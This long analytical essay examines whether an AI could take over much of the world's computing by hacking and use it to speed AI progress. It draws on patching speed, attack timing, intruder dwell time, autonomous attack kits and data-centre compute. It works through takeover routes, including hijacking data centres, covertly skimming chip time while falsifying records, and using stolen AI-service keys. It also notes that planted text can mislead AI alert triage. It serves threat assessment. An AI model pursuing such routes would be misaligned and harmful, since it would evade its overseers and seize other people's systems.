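The figures show which methods attackers chose, and that choice depends on the money and effort each method takes as well as on whether it would work. If a gang gets into a company with a stolen password, the attack doesn't show whether an exploit would also have worked. The figures also don't show what share of machines a set of exploits could reach, because they count successful attacks and leave out the machines that attackers never tried.

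Attackers gain a foothold in many organisations through business software that runs on servers open to the internet. The three flaws that Mandiant saw intruders exploit most often were in programs of this kind from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Such servers are a tiny share of the world's devices, but each can lead to a large company's internal network. An exploit for one of these programs may therefore reach many more machines than it can take over directly.

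Deception can add to coverage because it works across different kinds of software. A caller posing as the IT department can fool a Mac user as easily as a Windows user. If an attacker's exploits cover half of all machines, and it can trick the owners of 20% of the rest into giving it control, coverage rises to 60%. Deception fails on cameras and other devices that nobody sits in front of, unless the attacker deceives whoever manages them.

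Email filters have made mass phishing less useful, and Mandiant found that its share of intrusions fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025. Attackers moved to phone calls, in which a live person can answer questions and adjust the story. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, which covers only 35 campaigns, the median success rate for phone calls and text messages was 40% higher than for email. Calls take far more labour than emails, so until now they have been better suited to chosen targets than to millions of people. An AI that could hold a convincing conversation would remove much of that limit.

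Intruders rely least on software flaws when they break into cloud systems, where computing power is most concentrated. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant attributed 23% of cloud break-ins to voice phishing, 17% to compromised suppliers, 16% to stolen login details and only 6% to exploits. Criminals may have found it easier to deceive a cloud provider's customers than to attack the provider. All these break-ins happened before Mythos Preview existed, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard AI as the direct cause of breaches in 2025.

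## How quickly defenders fix flaws and notice break-ins

Defenders have to patch a flaw before attackers use it or, if they fail, find and remove the intruder before it gets what it wants. An AI that tried to take over most of the world's computers would have to break in before most owners patched their machines and finish before they removed it, all at nearly the same time.

### What a patch gives away

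Attackers can work out a flaw from what its patch changed. According to Google, as reported by the Hindustan Times, they find AI more useful for this than for finding zero-days, because finding a zero-day may mean searching the whole program, while a patched flaw (an n-day) can be found with little more than the versions before and after the patch and the maker's notes.

Suppose half of the machines that run a program have installed a patch 30 days after its release, and owners patch the same fraction of the remaining machines each day. After t days, the share still open to attack is 2^(−t/30), which is 98% on day 1 and 91% on day 4. A mass attack therefore doesn't need a secret flaw, because an attacker who waits for the patch and then takes four days to write an exploit can still use it on about nine-tenths of the machines that a zero-day would have opened.

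| Time until half of machines have the patch | Still open on day 1 | Still open on day 4 | Still open on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 79% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 10 days | 93% | 76% | 13% |
| 30 days | 98% | 91% | 50% |
| 60 days | 99% | 95% | 71% |

Speed helps an attacker most against owners who patch quickly. Attacking on day 1 instead of day 4 raises the share of machines still unpatched by only about 7 percentage points if half are patched within 30 days, but by about 40 points if half are patched within three days. An AI that writes exploits within hours therefore takes away much of the advantage of owners who patch quickly, who probably include the operators of large data centres. It makes little difference to owners who patch slowly, because they were open to attack anyway.

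Real owners don't patch at a steady rate. Lbath and colleagues cite research finding that a patch for programs on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines, whereas the formula gives about 100 days. Automatic updates help, though less than one might expect. Among 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent automatic updates reached half in 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days.

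In May 2026, India's cybersecurity agency asked organisations to fix actively exploited flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. At the 30-day rate in the example, only about 1% of machines would have the patch after 12 hours.

### Makers take about as long as before

Before owners can install a patch, the software's maker has to write one. Lbath and colleagues measured how long this takes using 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws found by researchers to makers and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. So far, AI has not sped the makers up or visibly overwhelmed them.

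The deadline may explain some of this stability, since a maker with 120 days has little reason to finish in 40. The median also leaves out unfixed flaws. The most recent quarter had the highest median in the series, 148 days, but its data covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, so the high figure could easily be due to chance.

Google has become somewhat faster at fixing flaws in its Chrome browser. Its developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report credited an AI system, they fixed the flaw in 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been clearer or more urgent than the others, so the difference doesn't show that AI made the repairs faster.

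### How soon attacks begin

Lbath and colleagues also looked for a change in how soon attacks begin, using a catalogue in which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists flaws once there is reliable evidence that somebody has attacked them. Neither of two measures showed a trend from 2022 to 2026. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay between record and listing was two to five days in every year. Between 24 and 30% of each year's entries appeared on or before the day of the record.

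Mandiant's figures seem to contradict this. The mean time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw it fixes fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five in 2023. In 2025 it was an estimated −7 days, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. Most of the fall happened before AI systems could find flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused that part.

A mean can also be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers use four flaws three days after the patch and a fifth 47 days before it. The mean is −7 days, but the median is three days. Companies also differ in which flaws they include and what date they count from. SafeBreach (2026), a security company, lists Mandiant's −7 days alongside a figure of 28.5 days from another company, Rapid7. Year-to-year changes in one company's figures are more informative than comparisons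 between companies.

### The first fully automatic attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers crossing "a significant threshold". Google's researchers had found a system called exploit_agent on a server left open to the internet. It monitored patches to popular web software, identified what each one fixed, wrote an exploit and used it on sites that had not updated. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that this was the first time Google had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without a human involved.

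The server held data stolen from victims, so the system was more than a demonstration. A note in the settings called it a pilot, and its operator seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held a program for removing other attackers' back doors, which fits the suggestion that intruders compete for machines. But removing a back door doesn't fix the flaw that let the other attacker in.

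An attack in August shows that taking four days to fix a flaw can be too slow. Two flaws in PaperCut, a program that offices use to manage printers, together let an outsider take control of the server. According to the Hindustan Times, security researchers used AI to build working exploits within a day of the flaws being announced. Four days after the announcement, an attacker who probably also used AI was attacking hundreds of organisations. In at least one of them, the attacker took over the most powerful account on the network within minutes of first getting in.

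Flaws that defenders find with AI can help attackers too. An AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its announcement, and five more groups were using it within seven. The discovery helped every customer who patched in time, but it harmed those who didn't, unless attackers would soon have found the flaw themselves.

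### Why the records and Google's report can both be right

Google also counted the flaws attackers were using. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. Zero-days rose from at least 8 a month to 11. Subtracting them leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, so n-days account for most of the increase. Google suggests that AI may have made it easier to turn patches into exploits, but has not shown that AI caused the rise.

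The increase in zero-days depends heavily on August 2026, when attackers used 22. The average over eight months was 11 a month, or about 88 in total, so the other seven months averaged about nine. That is close to the rate in 2023, when Google counted 100 in the whole year, according to SecurityWeek. An upward trend starting in August would be alarming, but one month isn't enough to establish one. The figures may also change, since Google Threat Intelligence Group revises them when it discovers past attacks.

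This is consistent with the finding that attacks start no sooner than before, because Google counted the flaws attacked, while Lbath and colleagues measured the delay before attacks began. If attackers went from 10.5 flaws a month to 18 and still took three days to start attacking each one, the count would rise by about 70% and the median delay would stay the same.

The delay also doesn't measure how many victims each attack reaches. CISA lists a flaw once, whether attackers use it on 50 websites or 50,000, so a system like exploit_agent could make attacks much broader without changing the delay. Because CISA needs evidence before it lists a flaw, its dates are also too coarse to show attackers cutting their time from one day to one hour.

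Lbath and colleagues' figures for attacks also cover an earlier period. They use CVE records published up to mid-July 2026, before the PaperCut attack and the quarter in which Google saw exploit_agent. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of change. Defenders may have kept up with more numerous and more severe flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues don't capture. The records aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

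AI can already work much faster than the typical attacker in the records. Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 later developed attacks on six releases of Firefox, using only information that was public when each release came out. Anyone can download that model, so attackers won't lack suitable AI for long.

Attackers also make mistakes with AI. *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (SiliconANGLE, May 2026) described a criminal group that planned to use an AI-built exploit on many victims. The group's errors in setting up the exploit probably hindered the plan, and the software's maker patched the flaw. After a patch for PHP in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online. Security teams also lost time to these, because they had to test them while watching for a real one.

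### Machines that never get the patch

Under the formula, every machine eventually gets the patch. Suppose instead that 10% never do, and that the formula holds for the rest, with half of them patched after 30 days. About 21% of all machines are then still vulnerable after 90 days, compared with 13% under the original formula. The share falls to about 10% after a year and stays there until owners replace the machines that never get the patch.

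In October 2026, a cyberattack disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Danfoss, which makes the controllers, said most of the systems that failed were older models that no longer received patches. Their owners could only have disconnected them, put other protection in front of them, or replaced them.

Equipment at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, usually gets patches, but attackers can reach it directly from the internet. Edge and security devices accounted for 14% of the flaws that Google saw attackers use in 2026. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of flaws already known to have been used in attacks.

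### What Project Glasswing has fixed

Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic also searched open-source programs itself and reported the flaws it found to the programs' maintainers.

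Maintainers fixed 1% or less of the flaws in the first month. By November they had fixed more, but still only a small part. Lbath and colleagues collected the figures used in the table.

| Who reported the flaws | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after an outside firm's review | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| Patch the Planet, another large programme | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
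| Big Sleep, a Google AI agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days (2021) | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| syzbot, an older automatic tester, within 90 days (2019–2023) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |

Anthropic's two rows add up to 629 fixes for 5,087 reports, or about 12%. Some of the other 4,458 reports may be recent, and a few may be mistaken. But most of them probably describe real flaws that attackers could also find with an AI similar to the one that found them.

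Maintainers fixed a larger share of the reports that an outside firm had reviewed, and nearly all of the small number from Big Sleep. A busy volunteer may well trust a checked report more than one among several thousand unchecked reports. But the programmes searched different software, and the flaws they found differed in age and severity, so Lbath and colleagues don't attribute the gap only to how the flaws were reported. The syzbot figure shows that maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed before AI began writing them.

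These figures exclude the flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own programs, where repairs seem to be much faster. Lbath and colleagues found three companies that released many times more fixes after scanning their own code than they had before. Public records omit some of the partners' fixes, because cloud companies often repair a flaw on their own servers without requesting a CVE record.

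On the gradual view, owners will learn to fix flaws about as fast as AI finds them. Companies with money and staff may be doing this, but open-source projects that receive thousands of reports from outside are not yet.

### Patches that AI writes

If maintainers can't keep up, AI could write the patches as well as the reports. Google's CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. OpenAI's Defense Factory, which serves selected partners, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes, according to Lbath and colleagues. Claude Code did far worse on the flaws from DARPA's contest. Experts judged 38% of its patches that passed the tests to be wrong.

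The two rates measure different things, however. A company withdraws a patch when somebody notices that it causes trouble, but a patch that leaves part of the flaw open may cause no trouble until an attacker finds the gap. The low withdrawal rate shows that the patches rarely broke anything, which matters a lot to owners who hesitate to install them, but it is weaker evidence that they removed every flaw.

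Writing patches faster also shortens only part of the delay. If AI cut the time from report to fix from 100 days to one, attackers would have far less time to discover the flaw independently. But once the patch came out, 91% of machines in the earlier example would still be vulnerable on day 4. More patches could also slow installation. An office that spends half a working day testing each patch needs two days to test four patches a month, but 20 days to test 40, which is about every working day in the month.

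Automatic installation would help more. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which software projects accepted 65% of automatic security updates to the libraries they used, and 3% of the updates stopped the software from building properly. They list installing a fix before its code becomes public as an open problem. A company that runs its software on its own servers can already do this, since customers don't install anything, but an open-source project usually can't, because anyone can read its changes as developers make them.

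Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* argues that defending "against machine-speed threats at human speed isn't feasible", and offers CodeMender as part of the answer. Google sells CodeMender, but the timing supports its argument for internet-facing systems. If attackers need only hours, owners who need a meeting before they install a patch will usually be too late.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

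In September 2026, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant advised customers of the networking product NetScaler to look for intruders before patching, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the increase mainly to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who infiltrate companies by taking IT jobs. The median is still much lower than in 2015, when it was 146 days.

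Victims found the intruder themselves in 52% of cases, and an outside organisation told them in 34%. The rest presumably heard from the attacker, for example in a ransom note. According to longform.social, the median time to discovery was nine days when victims found the intruder and 25 days when an outsider told them. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so they probably make defenders look faster than they are.

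Other reports give much longer times than Mandiant does. The 241 days that SafeBreach cites from IBM is the mean time to find and contain a breach, whereas Mandiant reports the median time to find one. A few intrusions that last for years can raise a mean a lot but barely change a median.

A median of 14 days to notice an intruder is far too slow against current AI systems. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to take over Zero Energy, a network with no defenders. The FBI has described real attacks in which hackers using ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit, went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level control in under three hours. If defenders had the same chance of noticing an intruder every hour, they would notice about 3% of intruders within 15.4 hours and 0.6% within three. To notice half within three hours, they would have to be 112 times as fast.

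A mass takeover is easier to notice than any one break-in. If an AI attacked 1,000 networks at once, and each had an independent 0.6% chance of noticing within three hours, the chance that nobody noticed in that time would be about 0.2%. Most victims would still notice too late to protect themselves. The attacker's success would then depend on how quickly the first alarm reached everyone else and whether they acted on it. If the AI already controlled all 1,000 networks by then, a warning could help only those it had not yet attacked.

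### Fast, noisy attacks

So far, automated attackers have not been good at hiding. Google's researchers wrote that current AI attack kits "trade stealth for velocity", according to Help Net Security. The kits generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in the code they write. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of the security company Palo Alto Networks tracked campaigns in which AI agents used standard hacking tools and left distinctive traces.

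An attack's noise helps defenders only if they can react in time. If a noisy attack were ten times as likely to be caught in any given hour as a quiet one, the median time to discovery would fall from 14 days to 1.4. An attacker who needed three hours would still finish unnoticed about 94% of the time. The FBI made the same point about ARTEX, saying that its traffic may well set off alarms but its attacks leave defenders little time to organise a response.

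The kits have also spread quickly. A developer published ARTEX in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. Researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the internet in early November. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another, they used a cloud backup service to get into more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts.

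Attacks that are easy to notice are a serious weakness in a takeover of the kind Wei Dai describes, because the AI must keep control of the computers it captures while it attacks better-defended sites. A thief who has copied a database still has the data if the theft is discovered the next day, but an AI running on hacked servers could lose them, since the owner can switch them off.

That weakness may not last. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated attacks without human control within three to six months, and expects them to become stealthier. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google expects espionage groups, which depend on secrecy, to use the present tools selectively because the tools are noisy and invent details.

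### AI that watches for intruders

Defenders can use AI to read alarms faster than people do. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the models reached some internal datasets and several credentials before the company noticed them, largely with its own AI, and stopped them. The company reported no sign of tampering with public models. Hugging Face later said the intrusion lasted four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, but the company has since corrected the duration.

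Detection within days is faster than Mandiant's median of two weeks, but it still gives a capable AI time to do a lot. Hugging Face employs many AI specialists, so a typical company would probably have done worse.

The broader evidence that AI detects break-ins well is weak. Lbath and colleagues cite a security company's system that ran for 120 days in real use. Its alarms were right 80% of the time, but that figure doesn't count the attacks it missed. A system that raised five alarms, four of them correct, and missed 50 other intrusions would also score 80%.

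In one test that counted misses, AI that sorted alarms dismissed at least 40.4% of those caused by an attack. If an attack set off five alarms and the AI had an independent 40.4% chance of dismissing each, it would dismiss all five only about 1% of the time. But those chances may not be independent, because an attacker who has learned to make one alarm look harmless may be able to do the same with the others. Attackers can also plant text in the records a model reads, and researchers have misled a model this way.

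A flood of activity can reveal an attack, but it can also hide one by overwhelming detection tools. After the FBI's warning about ARTEX, more than 800 security chiefs, researchers and others, some of whom had already suffered such attacks, held an emergency session. They warned in a briefing, summarised in Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, that logging and response systems may slow down or stop when many agents attack at once.

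Lbath and colleagues graded 15 defences and found no study that had tested any of them against an AI attacker. AISI plans to add defenders to its ranges, which would begin to provide such tests. The most useful result would be how often defenders removed the attacker before it gained control, because an alarm does little good if nobody acts on it in time.

### Signs that defenders are losing

Several existing measurements would show defenders falling behind.

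| Measurement | Latest figure | Sign of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from report to fix, Zero Day Initiative | 96–119 days a year, 148 in the latest quarter | Stays above 120 days with a normal number of cases |
| Share of bulk reports that outside maintainers fix | 5–26% | Falls as the number of reports grows |
| Zero-days that attackers use each month | 11 on average in 2026, 22 in August | Stays above 20 |
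| Median time to notice an intruder | 14 days | Stays at days while attacks take hours |
| Share of intrusions that victims find themselves | 52% | Falls year after year |

Dwell time is the easiest of these measures to misread, because it falls both when defenders get better and when criminals finish sooner and announce themselves with a ransom note. If AI let every gang steal a company's data and demand money on the same day, the median could drop from 14 days to one even though defenders had lost almost every time. The share of intrusions that defenders stop before the attacker gains administrator rights would be more informative.

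The most useful measure of patching would be the share of vulnerable machines still unpatched when the first large attack begins. It reflects both how fast owners patch and how fast attackers strike, and it shows how much of a program's user base an exploit can reach. The security chiefs' briefing similarly advises individual companies to count the fixes they have installed instead of the flaws they have found. If software makers published this figure for the 50 most widely used programs after every serious patch, a fall from 90% to 40% would be strong evidence that owners were catching up with attackers, even if the number of known flaws kept rising.

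## Whether hacking could make AI progress suddenly faster

Suppose owners patch security flaws too slowly, and an AI takes over a large share of the world's computers. That would suddenly speed up AI progress only if the AI was well ahead of rival systems, could use the computers for AI research, and kept control of them long enough to produce a better AI.

### How far ahead the leader is

On Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, Mythos Preview led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by only about four months. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true lead could have been much smaller or larger.

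Anyone can download an open-weight model, so how far these models lag behind the frontier shows how soon a similar hacking ability becomes available to everyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the same with its own tests (CAISI, 2026). On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

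An average lag can hide a large gap in one skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code by exploiting any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models did so for 20 of them on average. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It still finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

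Z.ai closed much of that gap within weeks. It considered its next model, GLM-5.3, so good at hacking that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. That difference is small enough to be chance. When Mythos Preview came out in April, foxphilip guessed in *5 Takes on Mythos* that open-weight models would take one to two years to catch up, but on this test they took about four months.

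The leading models had also improved in the meantime. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

The estimates of the lag depend on what each group measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses an index of hacking benchmarks, while Lbath and colleagues also looked for the first documented use on real software.

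| Estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.3, cited by Lbath and colleagues | about 4 |
| AISI, exercises and simulated networks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI on GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Lbath and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | about 8 |
| Lbath and colleagues, finding and proving flaws in real software | 10–14 |

The last row is an upper bound, because someone may have used an open-weight model in this way earlier without publishing it. None of the rows measures how long criminals take to attack with the new ability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time attackers take to switch models and the time until they use them. The estimates also leave out models that a company is still using only internally. If a company tests its best model for three months before release, its lead over outsiders is three months longer than the release dates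 suggest.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

A few months of progress can be decisive on a particular target, as it was on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but the improvement between these models was smaller on most other tests. Irregular reports that success on its FrontierCyber challenges rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at medium and from 17% to 39% at hard. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, called Elite. On another Irregular test, in which a model must carry out a whole attack, average success rose from 27% to 59%.

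One generation of progress roughly doubled the success rate on many tests, and on one network it went from no success to complete success. A leader may be able to break into some data centres that its closest rival can't, and both may fail to break into others.

AISI also measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the models behind it can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, so the advantage may now be larger.

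An AI developer whose hacking attempts fail 11% of the time has about a 10% chance of taking over all 20 computing centres in a campaign, if each attempt is independent. If developers halve their failure rate every two months, a leader four months ahead of that developer fails 2.75% of the time and has a 57% chance of taking all 20. With a seven-month lead, the chance is about 82%. If the failure rate halves only once a year, a seven-month lead raises the chance to just 22%.

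A lead of this size could therefore be enough for a surprise attack, which might take days. It is probably too short for one AI to remain unrivalled without attacking anyone. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models could match the Astra models' hacking ability in 2027. Rivals would also be defending their computers with AI only a few months behind the leader's.

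### Ten million ordinary PCs

The largest botnets have consisted of ordinary computers. Suppose an AI captures ten million PCs, each able to do five trillion calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 1,000 trillion a second at the precision developers often use for training. The PCs' combined theoretical speed would equal that of 50,000 H100s.

Hacked PCs would be much less useful in practice than their combined computing power suggests. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory. If each PC has 8 GB and can give all of it to the model, one copy needs 125 PCs. Each PC does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. If each step takes 50 milliseconds, mostly because of the delay on home internet connections, the model produces one token, or word fragment, every 6.25 seconds. An answer of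 1,000 tokens would take about an hour and three-quarters.

Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Most were probably text the model read, which a computer can process in large batches. But if the model had to write just 1% of them one after another, a chain of PCs would take 53 days, compared with 15.4 hours for the actual run.

The botnet could still do a lot of work that divides into separate pieces. For example, it could search thousands of programs for flaws at the same time. Ten million PCs make 80,000 chains of 125, and each chain could handle many requests at once, since 124 of its PCs would be waiting if it handled only one. The botnet would do badly at research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

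Training a new model on the PCs would be harder still, because machines that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to it. Sending 8 GB of updates would take 53 minutes at an upload speed of 20 megabits a second, but less than a fifth of a second over a data-centre link at 400 gigabits a second. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates less often, which would help, but the data-centre link is 20,000 times as fast.

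Smaller models avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. An AI could run such a model on any captured PC with a suitable card, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. These many small models could help the AI spread and perhaps do simple research tasks. They would be weaker than the AI itself, so it would not become more intelligent just by spreading.

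### Who owns the world's AI chips

Data centres don't have these weaknesses. Each one holds thousands of AI chips close together, connected by fast links, and its owner has already installed the software for training large models.

Epoch AI measures the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a total of more than 15 million in January 2026. The chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice as much as New York City. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

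The developers with the best models mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get most of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI used the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres to estimate that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 11% of the world total. All these figures are estimates from company statements and outside analysts, and the totals have risen during 2026.

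Ten million PCs would therefore add only 3% to OpenAI's computing power, even in theory. The true figure is lower, because Epoch counts calculations at a lower precision, at which an H100 is about twice as fast. A billion PCs would match 5 million H100s, but an AI would have to capture at least half of the world's PCs to get that much computing power.

To double OpenAI's computing power, an AI would need the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, about 16% of what the five largest owners have. That might take only a few break-ins, if each gave control of a whole cloud system. But it would be hard to hide. The chips would use more than a gigawatt, close to a quarter of New York City's consumption. Using idle chips would make the owner's electricity use jump, and using busy ones would slow or stop programs that customers were paying to run.

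A cautious AI might take only 5% of each chip's time and falsify the records to hide it. If it did this to every AI chip in the world, it would gain the equivalent of about 750,000 H100s, less than half of what OpenAI already had. The 5% is a guess, but if the share an AI could take unnoticed is small, secret hacking can't greatly increase the computing power available to a leading developer's AI.

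### Stolen accounts

Criminals already steal AI computing power in a simpler way, by taking a company's login details or access keys for an AI service and using it at the company's expense. The security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking in 2024, after attackers broke into a website's software and found keys to its owner's cloud accounts. Sysdig calculated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

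People who steal access to AI services often sell it. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer keys to get into its AI services and selling a tool that let others use those services to generate harmful images.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, $46,000 would pay for about 270 attacks. If its developer sold access to the same model, an AI could also use stolen accounts to run more copies of itself without having to copy its parameters or set up a data centre.

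LLMjacking is a poor basis for a takeoff, though. The AI company still runs the model, so it can see the requests, apply its safeguards and cancel the stolen key. The account's owner eventually sees the bill. Most AI services let customers use a model but not change it much, so a thief can't use them to train a better one. Keys to a cloud account that can rent AI chips would be more useful for training, up to the customer's limits on chips and spending.

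### Whether more computing power makes a better hacker

Wei Dai's argument depends on captured computers helping the AI break into better-defended ones. Captured computers would certainly let the AI attack more targets at once, but it is less clear whether they would help it break into harder ones.

AISI's tests, which record how far a model gets as it uses more tokens, provide some evidence that a better model can matter more than a longer attempt. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled with tokens left, and continuing for longer didn't get it through. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy also suggest that a better model can matter more.

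But these attempts were cheap, with a full run of 100 million tokens on GLM-5.2 costing an estimated $46. An AI with a stolen data centre could use 10,000 times as much computing power on one target, trying many approaches and combining what it learned, and nobody has published a test near that scale. If extra attempts mostly fail at the same point, Dai's AI would keep capturing computers only until it ran out of easy targets. It would then have to use those computers to train a better model before it could continue, which would take much longer than breaking in.

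### Whether more computing power speeds up AI research

AI research needs people or AIs to think of ideas, and computing power to test them. People who study AI progress still disagreed in 2026 about how far one can replace the other.

On one view, computing power limits AI progress. Many methods that help a small model make no difference to a large one, so researchers have to test them at close to full size. A company with a million AI researchers but no more chips than it has now would have a very long queue of untested ideas. If this view is right, stolen computers would be extremely useful.

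Better researchers need less computing power because they choose the most informative experiments, run them on small models, and stop early when the result is clear. AI researchers who did this very well could make rapid progress on the chips they already had. Hacked computers would then help less, and the leading developer might have a fast takeoff without them.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' work could replace computing power. It could do so fairly easily in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for frontier experiments growing with the size of the leading models. Ten years of data from four companies probably aren't enough to show which version is right, and they come from a time when people did nearly all the research.

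How much a capture would speed up research depends heavily on the effect of doubling the computing power. The table uses simple arithmetic to compare the speed of research before and after a capture under three assumptions about that effect.

| Who captures what | Increase in computing power | Doubling adds 19% to speed | Doubling adds 41% | Doubling doubles speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with 1.7 million H100s takes ten million PCs | 1.03 times | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
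| The same developer takes another 1.7 million H100s | 2 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| The same developer takes all 15 million | 8.8 times | 1.7 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Newcomer with 50,000 H100s takes 1.7 million | 35 times | 2.4 | 5.9 | 35 |

Research would have to go 12 times as fast to fit a year of progress into a month. A leading developer would not reach that speed even if it took over every AI chip in the world and its research sped up in proportion to its computing power. A newcomer could exceed that speed in the most favourable case, but would spend much of the time catching up with what the leaders already knew.

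The last column is more plausible than it may seem, because if AI does all the research, extra chips can run more researchers as well as more experiments. But a thousand copies of the same AI will often have the same idea, and some training runs take weeks no matter how many chips are available.

### When faster research feeds on itself

The table leaves out the main reason people expect a fast takeoff, which is that better AI could do better research. Suppose AI researchers take 100 days to double their software's efficiency, and the improved AI makes each later doubling in 20% less time than the one before (80 days, then 64, and so on). Any number of doublings would then take less than 500 days in total. If captured computers made all this research twice as fast, the limit would fall to 250 days.

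Now suppose each doubling takes 20% longer than the last because the easy improvements run out. The tenth doubling takes 516 days, or 258 with the captured computers. The extra computers make progress faster, but it still slows down over time.

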